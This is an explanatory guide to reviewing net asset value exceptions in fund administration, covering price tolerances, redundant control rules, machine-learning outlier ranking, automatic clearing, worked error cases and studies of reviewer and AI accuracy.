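The NAV-impact tolerance comes closest to what investors care about, because it measures the effect on the price at which they deal. However, it can miss small errors that add up. In a fund with 400 equal holdings, each weighs 0.25%, so a price has to move by 20% to reach the limit. If a wrong exchange rate overstates 160 dollar holdings by 1%, each adds 0.0025% to the NAV and none raises an exception, but together they overstate the fund by €2m. The firm can largely fix this by also applying the limit to holdings grouped by currency, price source and asset type. The firm should use the previous day's weights, because a price that wrongly drops to almost nothing also shrinks the holding's current weight.

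Most desks can reasonably flag prices that fall outside a volatility-adjusted tolerance or exceed the NAV-impact limit, and put those with the largest impact at the top of the queue. The stale-price check has to run separately, whichever tolerance the firm chooses.

Staff do not always apply the written tolerance. The vendor in the SEC case had a 5% daily tolerance for broker quotes, but the employee responsible for one group of notes had been trained to act only when a quote moved by at least 10%, and at times 20% or more. If reviewers routinely accept moves between 5% and 10% without examining them, the firm's real tolerance is 10%. The firm should either document and justify that tolerance or have someone examine those moves.

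### What a tighter tolerance does to an invented desk

Tightening the tolerance is the natural response when a wrong price gets through, but whether it helps depends on how much time the reviewers have. The figures in this example are invented.

A desk values 100 funds with 400 holdings each, so it handles 40,000 prices a day, of which 8 are wrong. The reviewers have a combined 12 hours before the deadline. A 5% tolerance flags 240 prices, which leaves 3 minutes for each, while a 3% tolerance flags 700, which leaves about 1 minute.

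| | 5% tolerance | 3% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Lines flagged | 240 | 700 |
| Wrong prices among them | 6 | 7 |
| False alarms | 234 | 693 |
| Time for each exception | 3 minutes | about 1 minute |
| Assumed detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong prices found, on average | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The tighter tolerance puts one more wrong price in front of the reviewers, yet they find fewer. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the detection rate falls from 80% to 60% when the time per exception falls by two thirds. If reviewers still find more than about 69% of the wrong prices they see with one minute per exception, the 3% tolerance is better. A firm therefore can't choose between the two tolerances from the number of exceptions alone. It needs some idea of how its own reviewers perform under time pressure, and few firms will have measured this. The example also leaves out any loss of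 attention from seeing almost nothing but false alarms.

Extra staff would solve the problem, but giving all 700 lines 3 minutes each would take 35 hours a day instead of 12. At a detection rate of 80%, the desk would then find 5.6 wrong prices, so the firm would pay for 23 more hours of work a day to find 0.8 more errors. The additional error is also likely to be small, since it moved the price by only 3% to 5%. On a holding that makes up 0.25% of a fund, a 4% error changes the NAV by 0.01%.

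Grouping the flagged lines by security is usually an easier remedy. Many of the 100 funds will hold the same securities, and a reviewer should not have to check the same price 30 times. If the 240 flagged lines concern 80 different securities, the reviewers have 9 minutes for each security. But a wrong decision then affects every fund that holds the security.

### How redundant rules multiply exceptions

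A desk can also create extra work without changing its tolerances, by running several rules that react to the same fault. The zero-cost rule from the Dublin study, HLD01, multiplies the transaction price by the number of shares and the exchange rate. If the dollar rate is missing and the system treats it as zero, the rule fails for every dollar holding. Other rules may also fail because the holding's market value is zero or has dropped by 100% since yesterday. The reviewer then has several exceptions for each holding, all with one cause. If each of the 240 lines on the invented desk failed two rules and the system listed every failure separately, there would be 480 exceptions and 90 seconds for each.

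LeKhac and colleagues tried to find such overlaps automatically. They drew each rule's formula as a tree, with the calculation at the top and its inputs below. If one rule's tree contained another's entire tree, the software classed the rules as correlated. A second step compared the remaining rules to see whether one failed whenever another did. In one fund's set of 47 rules, the software classed 8 as redundant, or 17% (the paper prints 19%). In a larger set of 145 rules, it found 73 correlated ones. The researchers concluded that a single rule about holdings made two others unnecessary.

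Finding overlaps between rules by hand is slow enough to need software. An expert spent a full working day of 8.5 hours looking for overlaps among 20 rules, and checking the results against real data took about four more days. The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, from 190 pairs for 20 rules to 4,950 for 100. Funds usually have 50 to 100 rules, so at the same pace the search alone would take about 26 working days for a fund with 100. Even with software, the team spent more than a month converting 100 rules from text into formulas by hand.

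Deleting 73 rules on this evidence would be unwise. A rule can contain another rule's formula and still fail for a different reason. For instance, a limit on a holding's share of the fund uses the holding's market value, but it catches a different problem from a rule that looks for a market value of zero. The study also did not measure how many fewer exceptions the smaller rule sets would have produced, or whether they would have missed any real errors. It is safer to use such an analysis to group related failures, so that the reviewer sees one exception with a list of the rules it broke. The firm can then retire a rule when its records show that the rule has never found anything on its own.

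### Ranking exceptions with machine learning

When a machine-learning model ranks items by how unusual they are, reviewers can work down the list until they run out of time. Two papers from 2026 tested such rankings, one on a bank's valuations and the other on company accounts. Neither used fund NAVs, and both planted artificial errors because nobody had a reliable record of real ones.

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, used daily figures for 183 credit derivatives at UBS, where Peysakhovich works, from 129 trading days in the first half of 2025. They used the first 89 days to teach the models what was normal and planted eight kinds of error in the other 40. The errors included one-day jumps, values 100 or 1,000 times too large or too small, reversed signs, sudden zeros, and values that froze for three days or drifted for ten or more. They tested six statistical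 methods separately, then built an ensemble that combined the scores of the more useful ones.

On the trades' present values, the figures most like fund prices, the ensemble found 201 of 278 planted errors and raised 73 false alarms among 5,187 correct values. One of the single methods found more errors, 218, but at the cost of 730 false alarms. Another, a close relative of the volatility-adjusted tolerance, wrongly flagged 2% of correct values in one dataset and 14% in another, so a setting that works for one kind of data can't simply be copied to the next. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, ranged from 61% to 75% across four datasets in the detailed results. (The abstract gives a range of 61% to 79%.)

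None of the six methods found any of the frozen values. Yesterday's value was normal, so the same value today looks normal too. A fixed rule that flags any value identical to the previous day's found all of them, with no false alarms. The paper describes the missed values as a structural failure of statistical methods, which goes slightly too far, because a model given the number of days since the last change could learn to spot a frozen price. But somebody would have to think of stale prices to supply that input, and by then it is easier to write the rule. Derivative valuations change nearly every day, but many bonds and private assets have unchanged prices for good reasons, so the rule will raise false alarms when applied to funds.

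The ensemble also detected slow drift poorly. It found at best 58% of the drifting values, and none in the most volatile dataset.

These results probably overstate the ensemble's performance. The researchers chose its settings using the same planted errors they tested it on. The market shock of April 2025 fell in the learning period, so the test does not show how many false alarms the system would raise during a new one. The largest problem for a NAV desk is that errors made up about 5% of the present values in the test, while on the invented desk they make up 0.02% of prices. If the ensemble detected errors and raised false alarms at the same rates on that desk, it would flag about 6 of the 8 wrong prices along with some 560 correct ones. Roughly one flag in 100 would be a real error, compared with nearly three in four in the paper. The ensemble would create more review work than the plain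 5% tolerance while flagging the same number of errors. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore of little use without the share of errors in the test data.

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, studied which errors a reviewer would see when working from a ranked list. Auditors have to test the entries in a company's ledger but can examine only a few closely. The researchers planted five types of error in four real ledgers of 3,461 to 279,975 entries, ran nine detectors to rank the entries, and assumed that the auditor would read the first 100 on each list.

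On the largest ledger, three detectors looked almost perfect, with planted errors filling an average of 98 of the first 100 places on their lists. But at least 95.8 of those 98 errors were of a single type, entries posted to an account that the company had never used before. An auditor who worked through the first 100 entries would have seen very few errors of the other four types. Another detector found only 34 errors, but they covered at least two types. It scored higher than the other three when the researchers limited the credit for each type to an equal share of the 100 places.

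No detector reliably caught errors that used a never-used account on the other side of the entry. The best result on any ledger was 15%, mainly because of how the researchers had prepared the data. Each main account had its own column, so a new one stood out, but the software described most accounts on the other side only by how often they appeared. A similar technical choice in a NAV system could hide a class of errors without anyone on the desk knowing.

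The researchers also used a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries that contained eight types of error. For five of the nine detectors, 96 to 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate ones on rarely used accounts, such as wages and rent. These detectors flagged rare entries, most of which were correct. Payments that referred to an unrelated transaction were especially hard to find. Even a model given labelled examples ranked none of the 20 such payments in its first 1,000 entries. Simply comparing each payment with the transaction it was recorded as settling put all 20 in the first 1,000. The detectors scored each record by itself, but the evidence of this error was in the relationship between two records. Position matching also depends on a relationship between records, so a model that uses only prices cannot replace it.

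In a simulation on the synthetic ledger, feedback from reviewers helped a model find more errors but few additional types of error. The model, which learned from the reviewer's decisions after every 25 entries, found 68 errors in 100 reviews, compared with 40 for a ranking that never changed. The average number of error types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The model had learned to find more of what the reviewer had already confirmed. This is only three runs on artificial data from the first author's own research group, but it is a warning for administrators whose models learn from past exceptions, because errors that no reviewer has recognised will not appear in the labels.

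Both papers conclude that fixed rules should stay. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki treat the stale-value rule as mandatory, and Gronewald and colleagues would keep rule-based tests that follow a chain of documents. Machine learning is still useful for ordering a long queue, but a desk that uses it should reserve part of the reviewers' time for each kind of check, so that 200 price movements cannot keep them from reaching the only suspicious accrual. The desk should count how many types of error the reviewers reach each night, as well as how many errors.

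### When software may clear an exception alone

*Rethinking Automation in Fund Administration* (2026), by the chief technology officer of Formidium, which sells fund administration services, describes a process in which predictable steps run without interruption and people step in "only when something genuinely breaks". If software classifies a break as not genuine, it has cleared an exception, even if the firm calls this filtering. A model that removes suspected false alarms before anyone sees them should therefore meet the same standard as other software that clears exceptions.

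In the SEC case, clients of the price vendor could challenge a price through an online portal. The portal automatically rejected most challenges to single-broker prices, and no employee looked at them. It rejected them on the grounds that the price was a broker quote, even though reliance on a single broker was what made the price doubtful.

The FCA's list of pricing controls sets no conditions for automatic clearing, so firms have to write their own. It is reasonable to let software clear an exception alone if:

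- a separate record explains the whole difference, with nothing left over;
- a fixed rule makes the decision, so that anyone can run it again and get the same answer;
- the amount is small, both for the single item and for everything the software has cleared in that fund that day;
- a wrong decision would soon come to light, because the item returns to a reviewer if it has not disappeared within a day or two;
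- the fund has held this type of asset long enough for the firm to know what its normal exceptions look like.

In the earlier break, the custodian shows 120,000 shares and the books show 100,000. If the manager's late trade file contains one purchase of exactly 20,000 shares with the right settlement date, the software can book the trade and close the break, provided the amount is within the limit. A language model might read an email about the trade, but its summary should not count as the separate record. A 7% price move that a second vendor confirms is a worse candidate for automatic clearance, because the firm rarely knows that the two vendors used different sources. Software should not clear a stale price just because the provider has confirmed it, since the confirmation adds no new information. The firm must also log every automatic clearance and make it eligible for later sampling,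 because otherwise nobody will look at it.

Errors can pass even a strict filter. Manoj and colleagues built a system for scientific data that stopped 402 of 816 candidate values. When they compared 112 of the accepted values with a trusted reference, they found 30 defective. Simple additional checks, mostly fixed rules from physics, would have caught 21 of the 30.

Clearing even one wrong price can cancel the benefit. Suppose software clears 120 of the 240 exceptions on the invented desk, which doubles the reviewers' time for each remaining exception to 6 minutes. If all six wrong prices are still in the queue, the extra time can only help. If the software has cleared one of them, the reviewers have to find 96% of the other five to match the 4.8 they found before.

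## Clearing an exception: the steps of a real check

The easiest way to clear an exception is to check the flagged number against a second source. That works when the number is wrong, but not when the price is right and the share count is wrong, as with the unbooked share split.

The six steps below are a practical routine rather than a legal requirement. Regulators' guidance covers parts of it, mainly how to treat doubtful prices and what records to keep. The order of the steps is based on reasoning, not studies. The worked cases are invented and use the same €500m fund, with 25m units at €20.00 each.

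### The six steps

1. State what would have to be true for the item to be right. A holding's value is its price multiplied by its quantity (and by an exchange rate, if the security is foreign), so anyone who accepts the value accepts all of these. Writing the condition down takes a few seconds and usually shows which record would settle the matter.

2. Get evidence that doesn't come from the flagged feed. A screenshot of the accounting system only shows what the feed put there. A company's announcement, a custodian's statement or a signed contract is better. Outside prices also need tracing to their origin. When the SEC adopted Rule 2a-5 on how funds value investments that lack a reliable market price, its release in the Federal Register (2021) noted that a pricing service may rely on assumptions supplied by the fund's own manager. The manager's opinion then comes back looking like an independent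 price.

3. Test the price, the quantity and the event behind them, even if the software flagged only one of the three. The event might be a trade, a dividend or a change in the company's shares.

4. Estimate the effect on the NAV if the item is wrong. This tells the reviewer how much time the item deserves and who needs to hear about it. Under Rule 2a-5, the SEC accepts the industry's convention of one cent or 0.5% as a reasonable test of a material error. A small effect is a reason to spend less time, but the reviewer still has to find the cause, because the same fault may be larger in another fund.

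5. Accept, correct or escalate. Accept only if the evidence explains the whole difference. Correct only if a source document shows the right figure and the reviewer has the authority to enter it, then run the checks again. Escalate everything else, including items that look fine but that nobody can explain.

6. Record the reason and the evidence so that another person could repeat the decision. For fair values, the SEC expects enough documentation for an outsider to verify the result, though not to recreate it fully. Most NAV exceptions are much simpler than a valuation model, so a desk can reasonably hold itself to the higher standard.

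### A share consolidation that nobody booked

The fund owns 1,000,000 shares at €5.00, a holding that makes up 1% of its assets. The company consolidates its shares, replacing every ten with one, and the price goes to €50.00. The feed picks up the new price, but nobody has updated the number of shares in the fund's records.

| | Shares | Price | Value of holding | NAV per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
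| Yesterday | 1,000,000 | €5.00 | €5m | €20.00 |
| Today, correct | 100,000 | €50.00 | €5m | €20.00 |
| Today, new price but old share count | 1,000,000 | €50.00 | €50m | €21.80 |
| Today, new share count but old price | 100,000 | €5.00 | €0.5m | €19.82 |

The software flags a 900% rise in the price. If the reviewer asks a second vendor, gets a quote of €50.00 and clears the exception, the NAV is overstated by 9%.

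A check on the whole NAV should also fail, because the fund has apparently gained 9% while its benchmark has hardly moved. The failure helps only if the reviewer treats it as new information. Someone in a hurry will trace the gain to this holding, see that a colleague has already confirmed the price, and clear this exception too by giving that irrelevant confirmation as the reason for the rise in the NAV.

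The reviewer catches the mistake at the first step of the routine. For the holding to be worth €50m, the company would have to be worth ten times as much as yesterday. If it isn't, the number of shares has changed. The company's notice gives the ratio and the effective date, and the reviewer changes the position to 100,000 shares.

Position matching will not reveal the missed consolidation if the custodian has not processed it either, because both records will show 1,000,000 shares. Correcting the fund's books will then create a break that lasts until the custodian processes the consolidation. The reviewer should record the reason for the break, or the next person may mistakenly change the position back to 1,000,000.

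The reviewer should also check whether the consolidation explains the entire movement. Suppose the new price is €46.00. The consolidation accounts for a rise to €50.00, so the holding has also lost 8% of its value today, and that fall may need its own explanation. It is easy to overlook because the price seems to have risen by 820%.

In the last row of the table, someone has updated the share count but not the price. Because the price has not changed, a price-movement check flags nothing. The NAV is 0.9% too low, just short of the 1% threshold for a Luxembourg equity fund. Comparing the holding's value before and after the consolidation catches both versions of the error, since a consolidation does not in itself change that value.

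### A dividend booked twice

The fund owns 400,000 shares of a company that pays a dividend of €0.75 a share, or €300,000 before any tax. The custodian's feed enters the dividend in the books, and an accountant who has received the same notice by email enters it again. The bank's statement shows one receipt of €300,000. Matching software pairs the receipt with one of the entries and reports the other as a break, because it has no matching receipt at the bank.

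On screen, this looks like a dividend that is due but has not arrived. A reviewer who looks up the company's announcement will find that the dividend is real and the amount is right, and may well accept the break as a timing difference. But the announcement can't show whether the dividend was entered once or twice.

What would have to be true is that the fund is owed another €300,000. The reviewer can test that with one line of arithmetic:

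dividend received + dividend still owed = shares held when the entitlement was fixed × dividend per share − tax withheld

The right-hand side is €300,000 if there is no tax. The bank has already received €300,000, so nothing more is owed, and the second entry has to be removed.

The error overstates the fund by 0.06%, or 1.2 cents a unit, so the NAV comes out at €20.01. That is far below any Luxembourg threshold. For errors of that size, the CSSF considers it sufficient to correct the source and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Here the source is that the feed and the accountant both book dividends. If the reviewer only reverses the entry, the next dividend may be booked twice too.

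This error is harder to spot when it produces no cash break. Funds normally record a dividend as money owed to them when the shares begin to trade without it, then move it to cash when the payment arrives. If the duplicate is in the money owed, the cash agrees with the bank but the NAV is still too high. The formula also detects this version because it counts both cash and money owed.

The duplicate may have been in the books for several days, in which case the published NAVs for those days were wrong too. Circular 24/856 requires the administrator to have procedures for detecting and assessing errors and for notifying the fund or its manager where appropriate. When a published NAV contains a significant error, the administrator needs the approval of the fund or its manager to correct it. A reviewer should therefore never just correct today's books without reporting the error.

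### A bond with one broker's quote

The fund holds €10m face value of a corporate bond at a price of 96, so its books value the holding at €9.6m. The price comes from a vendor that passes on one broker's quote. The price has not changed for 12 trading days, so the stale-price check flags it. The vendor asks the broker, who repeats 96.

If 96 is still right, yields on similar bonds should not have changed much. The reviewer finds three bonds with a similar maturity and credit rating that do trade. Their yields have risen by between 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points since the quote last moved. This bond has a duration of about 4, so its price should fall by roughly 4% for each percentage point rise in its yield. That gives a fall of 3.2% to 4.8%, to a price between about 91.4 and 92.9. If so, the fund's value is overstated by roughly €310,000 to €460,000, or 1.2 to 1.8 cents a unit.

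This is good evidence that 96 is too high, but it does not establish the right price. There may be news about this company, such as a takeover by a stronger one, that makes its debt safer. The reviewer has reason to challenge the quote but no figure to replace it with, so this is a case to escalate.

For a US fund, Rule 2a-5, reproduced on FindLaw, counts a market quotation as readily available only if it is an unadjusted price from an active market for the identical investment, the fund can access it on the valuation date, and it is reliable. One broker's quote for a bond that rarely trades can hardly meet that test, so the fund must determine a fair value in good faith, with the quote as only one input. Luxembourg's default rule for funds sold to the public is similar in requiring a fund to use the probable sale value, estimated with care and in good faith, when there is no stock exchange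 quotation.

The SEC accepts that there may be a range of reasonable fair values, so if the quote had been 92.50, the reviewer could have accepted it and filed the comparison with the three bonds.

The portfolio manager might object that the fund will hold the bond until it is repaid at 100, so 96 is, if anything, cautious. Under the SEC's release, however, planning to hold a bond to maturity generally does not justify valuing it at face value if the fund could not reasonably expect to receive about that much for it in today's market.

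### Price challenges and overrides

In a price challenge, the fund formally tells a vendor that it thinks a price is wrong and asks for a review. The SEC first proposed that funds should set criteria in advance for when to make one. Many fund managers and industry bodies objected that fixed thresholds would lead to mechanical challenges to reasonable prices and miss doubtful prices that met none of the criteria. The SEC agreed, and the final rule instead requires a process for making challenges, which generally should outline the circumstances that call for one. A desk can still use a tolerance to select prices for review, but a person should decide which ones to challenge.

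The SEC thinks a pricing service might generally give higher valuations to keep its customers, even without pressure from any particular manager. A challenge desk that disputes only prices that seem too low would make the problem worse.

No rule lists everything that a challenge file should contain. The SEC counts working papers on price challenges and stale prices as appropriate documentation, and CohnReznick recommends documenting each challenge whatever its outcome. Together with the needs of the next reviewer, that suggests the following contents, with the bond as the example:

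- the bond's identifying code, the price of 96, the name of the vendor and the date the quote last changed;
- the range of 91.4 to 92.9, with the three comparable bonds, their yields and where the yields came from;
- the estimated effect on each fund that holds the bond;
- what the fund asked the vendor, including whether the broker would actually trade at 96;
- the vendor's answer and any new evidence in it;
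- the price the fund used in the meantime, and who chose it.

CohnReznick would also keep the bond flagged until the fund sells it, then compare the sale price with the vendor's last value. If the fund sells at 92 while the vendor still shows 96, the fund has strong evidence for the next dispute. Repeated sales close to the vendor's prices would suggest that the desk's estimates need improvement.

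Until the vendor answers, the fund may need to replace the price with its own, which is called an override. Overrides are dangerous because they let someone inside the firm choose a price that affects the fund's performance and the manager's fees. In the United States, a fund's board can delegate fair valuation to a "valuation designee", usually the investment adviser. The designee must identify which staff may override a price and have a process for reviewing what they do.

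The portfolio manager may supply information but may not determine the value, either directly or by exerting substantial influence. The SEC's example of undue influence is a value based solely on information from the portfolio manager. Some respondents wanted to exclude portfolio managers because their pay often depends on the fund's returns. Others pointed out that portfolio managers often know the holdings best. The SEC's compromise is workable for the bond because the portfolio manager can tell the valuation committee about a possible takeover, but the committee has to find out whether the information is true.

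An administrator may help with all this, but the designee stays responsible, according to the SEC's *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value*, a staff guide for small firms. A reviewer at the administrator should therefore not be able to enter a new price on a colleague's verbal instruction. Under a contract reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Pricing of Securities Clause in Contracts*, a client that wants a different price must put it in writing and identify each security by its code.

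International guidance is moving in the same direction. According to the CSSF's *IOSCO publishes Final report on Valuing Collective Investment Schemes (CIS)* (2026), IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, updated and merged its older valuation principles in June 2026, partly because more funds now hold assets that are hard to value. Simmons & Simmons' *IOSCO publishes recommendations on the valuation of CIS* (2026) lists 13 recommendations, including a documented process for overrides with proportionate oversight, and records that demonstrate compliance. The recommendations cover public open-ended funds other than money market funds, and national regulators decide whether and how to apply them.

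An override also needs an end date. If the committee sets the bond at 92 and nobody looks at it again, the fund has replaced the broker's stale price with a stale price of its own. Making the override expire each day unless someone renews it is a nuisance, but it prevents this.

Administrators often limit their liability for prices that others supply. A BNY Mellon clause in Law Insider's *Process risk* excludes liability for inaccurate prices from the adviser or another pricing source. The same clause commits the bank to following its procedures for identifying exceptions, and to researching pricing inaccuracies and resolving or escalating them. Under terms like these, an administrator doesn't promise correct prices, but it does promise a real review, and it fails to provide one if its reviewers clear exceptions without reading them.

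### When software writes the explanation

A language model might note that the price rose from €5.00 to €50.00 because a one-for-ten share consolidation took effect today, add that a second vendor confirms the new price, and recommend that the reviewer accept it. Every fact in the note is true, but the recommendation is wrong because the books still show the pre-consolidation 1,000,000 shares.

The reviewer should first open the cited source. It may not mention the consolidation, or it may be a notice about a different share class or a proposal that shareholders have not yet approved. If the source is the flagged feed or a summary that the model wrote earlier, the explanation has no independent support.

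The notice is genuine, so opening it is not enough. The reviewer also has to work out what else must be true if the explanation is right, and check that against a record the model did not cite. If the company has replaced every ten shares with one, the fund must now own 100,000 shares. The reviewer can settle this in less than a minute by checking the share count in the books.

The same approach works for the other two cases. If the cash break is attributed to a late dividend, the bank should not yet have received that dividend, but the bank statement shows that it has. If the bond price is justified in a note on the grounds that comparable bonds are stable, the reviewer should pick a few comparable bonds without using the model's list.

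A model can also go wrong because of a document it never read. Ocorian's *Who checks the machine?* (2026), an article by a fund administrator, describes tools that reconcile a private fund's accounts perfectly with its partnership agreement but miss a side letter or a cut in the management fee. Suppose the fee falls from 2% to 1.5% of €200m when the investment period ends, and the tool misses the change. Investors then pay €1m a year too much, though the accounts still reconcile. Ocorian advises checking first that the documents the AI used are complete and up to date, then recalculating a material figure or tracing a treatment back to the relevant provision. The firm sells such checks, so it has an interest in recommending them, and it presents no evidence of how many errors they find. The advice is still good, but to follow it the reviewer needs a list of the documents that should exist,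 and that list can't come from the model.

Whether the reviewer reads the suggestion before or after forming a view probably matters, since studies in other fields have found that suggestions sway reviewers. A reviewer who reads "late dividend" first will tend to look for the dividend, and will find it, while one who starts with the bank statement and the books will ask why there are two entries and one receipt.

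The argument for reading the suggestion first is that the model may have found a notice the reviewer would have missed, and that people can become attached to their own first guess. It also saves time. If forming an independent view first took one extra minute for each of the 240 exceptions on the invented desk, it would add 4 hours to a 12-hour job.

A sensible compromise is to require the independent view only where a mistake would do the most harm: items with a large effect on the NAV, asset types that are new to the fund, and prices that depend on one source. For these, the software can show the figures but hide its suggestion until the reviewer has entered a likely cause and named the record that would confirm it. If the reviewer's explanation differs from the software's, neither should be accepted automatically. The reviewer goes back to the records, and the log keeps both views.

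### The second approver

The consulting and accounting firm RSM's *AI in fund administration isn’t a cost-cutting exercise* (2026) recommends an enhanced second review when AI flags a valuation exception, with fund accountants or valuation committees approving any adjustment. It does not describe what the second reviewer should do differently, which is the difficult part. If the first reviewer confirms the incorrect €50.00 price and the approver confirms it again, the error remains in the valuation.

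The approver should try to start from a different place than the first reviewer, who usually begins with the flagged item. The approver can begin with the result and ask, for example, why a holding that was 1% of the fund yesterday is more than 9% of it today, or who could have lost the €45m that the fund has supposedly gained. Such questions don't depend on the first reviewer's notes and take very little time.

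For items with a large effect on the NAV, the approver should also open the decisive piece of evidence and repeat the calculation. Doing that for all 240 exceptions isn't practical, so the approver can pick a few small accepted items each day and rework them from the source, without telling the first reviewer in advance which ones.

Ocorian describes a related problem in work that passes between firms, where each party assumes that the one before has validated the analysis. The same can happen within one firm, when a reviewer checks less carefully because an approver will look at the item, and the approver checks less carefully because a reviewer already has. To avoid this, the log should list what each of them tested, since "Approved by two people" does not show whether either of them checked the share count.

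### When to estimate and when to delay

As the deadline approaches, a reviewer with an unresolved exception will feel pressure to accept it. It is better to release the NAV with a documented estimate for that item, or to release it late.

An estimate is suitable when the possible error is small and the range is known, as with the bond. The valuation committee can price it at 92, near the middle of the range, and any remaining error will probably be well under a cent a unit. Under Luxembourg's circular, a NAV is presumed correct if the fund has applied its rules consistently and in good faith, using up-to-date and reliable information available at the time. A reasoned estimate can meet that standard, but it would be hard to defend accepting a quote that has not moved for 12 days without examining it.

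An estimate does not help with the consolidation. Ignoring the day's market movement, the NAV is either €20.00 or €21.80, so the midpoint of €20.90 is certainly wrong. The administrator should hold the NAV until somebody finds the company's notice. If it releases €21.80 when the correct NAV is €20.00, and investors redeem 250,000 units that day, the fund pays out €450,000 too much and has to try to recover it from people who have left. A late NAV inconveniences everyone who processes orders and may make the fund miss a deadline for publishing its price, but it nearly always does less harm than a wrong one.

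Between these cases, a reasonable rule is to delay if the worst plausible error would reach the fund's materiality threshold, and otherwise to estimate. The administrator should agree this rule with the manager beforehand, because it is hard to think clearly ten minutes before the cut-off. Anyone who receives an estimated NAV should know that it is an estimate and when to expect the final one.

Neither option should become routine. IOSCO recommends that open-ended funds be valued on every day that investors deal, and that valuations not be stale or inaccurate. American rules let a fund estimate its NAV between one day's closing calculation and the next (FindLaw, *Definition of “current net asset value”*), but that permission does not cover the closing NAV.

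If a US fund discovers a material error in a valuation it has already released, the valuation designee has to notify the board within five business days after learning of it. If it's unclear whether the error is material, the SEC expects the designee to find out promptly. If the designee still doesn't know after 20 business days, it should tell the board so within the next five.

### Telling a check from a signature

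Someone who was not present at the review can often tell from the log whether the reviewer examined an exception. These invented entries are for the three cases.

| Exception | Signature | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up 900% | "Price confirmed with second vendor." | "One-for-ten consolidation effective today, company notice attached. Share count corrected from 1,000,000 to 100,000. Value €5m before and after. Custodian not yet updated, so expect a break tomorrow." |
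| Cash break of €300,000 | "Dividend, timing." | "400,000 × €0.75 = €300,000, received in full per bank statement. Second entry was a duplicate, now reversed. Asked for manual dividend entries to stop." |
| Bond price unchanged for 12 days | "Broker reconfirmed 96." | "Yields on three similar bonds up 0.8 to 1.2 points since last change. Escalated. Valuation committee set 92 for today. Challenge sent to vendor." |

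Each entry on the right cites evidence from outside the flagged feed and gives a reason specific to that exception. The note "Dividend, timing" could be applied to many other breaks, and reviewers on many desks probably use it that way.

A specific reason used to be fairly good evidence that a person had looked, because it took some work to write. A language model can now draft entries like those on the right in seconds, whether the decision is correct or not. An auditor or client who wants to know whether the review was real should therefore take a few entries, open the attached documents and repeat the arithmetic. A log record that the reviewer opened the documents before approving the item also helps.

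An outsider can't tell from the log alone whether the reviewer could have stopped the release. They can ask who can hold a NAV, when someone last did, and what happened to that person. If a reviewer needs permission from the manager responsible for releasing the NAV on time, an objection raised ten minutes before the deadline is unlikely to change anything.

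## How many errors human reviewers catch

Searches of the web and a large archive of research papers found no published error-detection rate for people who review NAVs or fund accounts. Administrators may well have measured it privately. LeKhac and colleagues call manual NAV work prone to human error but give no figure.

Fund managers can only report the issues they know about, so surveying them can't show how many errors go unnoticed. Financial IT's *Milestone Group finds 60% of fund managers have experienced NAV issues* reports that, in a survey by the software vendor Milestone Group, managers with clear oversight systems had identified every issue in good time. They would have given the same answer if half of the errors had gone unnoticed.

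A large fund administrator tested NAV software from OnCorps, a Boston vendor of AI agents, by planting errors. OnCorps' *NAV Oversight AI* reports that the software caught "a significant percent" of them and that the customer judged 96% of the exceptions worth seeing. The 96% shows that there were few false alarms, but the share of errors caught matters more, and the document gives no figure for it. The test also measured software, not human reviewers. A separate OnCorps brief describes an experiment in which people worked through 50 puzzles, but it doesn't give the share of errors they found, and it calls the same outcome false negatives in one sentence and false positives in the next.

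Older accounting research has a similar gap. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, co-written by Arnold Wright of Boston College, notes that earlier studies mostly used errors that auditors had detected, on the assumption that few errors stayed hidden or that the hidden ones resembled the others. Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know the total number of errors, usually because they planted them or had the same material examined again far more thoroughly. The studies that come close to this are about spreadsheets, medicine and computer code, while the best evidence from accounting measures something slightly different.

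### Accountants working with generative AI

The main field study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), combined a survey of 277 accountants with hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The transactions came from a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. Nine of the accountants worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, so they were not a representative sample of the profession. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, about 10% used AI every day and another 10% had never tried it.

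Accountants who used AI closed the month-end books 7.5 days sooner. This is a 35% fall, from an average of 21.6 days to 14.1, according to the blog post. AI users also supported 55% more clients a week. Extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry and put some of that time into quality assurance and talking to clients.

Choi and Xie's main measure of quality was the level of detail in the ledger, which they measured by counting the different accounts a firm used to categorise its transactions. It rose by 12%. Splitting "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits gives readers more information, but a bonus wrongly posted to "meals" adds as much detail as one posted correctly, so the 12% rise doesn't show that errors fell.

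The productivity figures also need some caution. According to Journal of Accountancy, the survey covered three consecutive working weeks and relied on the accountants' own reports. The firms had chosen to use AI, and a well-run firm may both buy new software early and close its books quickly. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in their registration of a randomised test. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants to categorise transactions and reconcile accounts, some of them with AI. In a pilot, people randomly given AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than people without it.

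Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the software gave a suggestion a low confidence score, its own estimate of how likely the suggestion is to be right. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that less experienced accountants were more likely to accept suggestions at face value, even when the software had marked them as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that junior staff may also make too little use of good suggestions. MIT Sloan's account says the difference may be because experienced staff understand the scores better. It also reports that accountants still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

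Staff with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which take more judgment.

This is decent evidence that experience changes how people supervise software. It doesn't show how many errors anyone caught, because an accountant who steps in can also replace a correct category with a wrong one. A NAV desk could reasonably send low-confidence exceptions to senior staff, but it should not let juniors approve high-confidence ones without checking them. In the unbooked share consolidation, for example, software could be rightly confident that the new price was €50.00 while the share count was wrong by a factor of ten.

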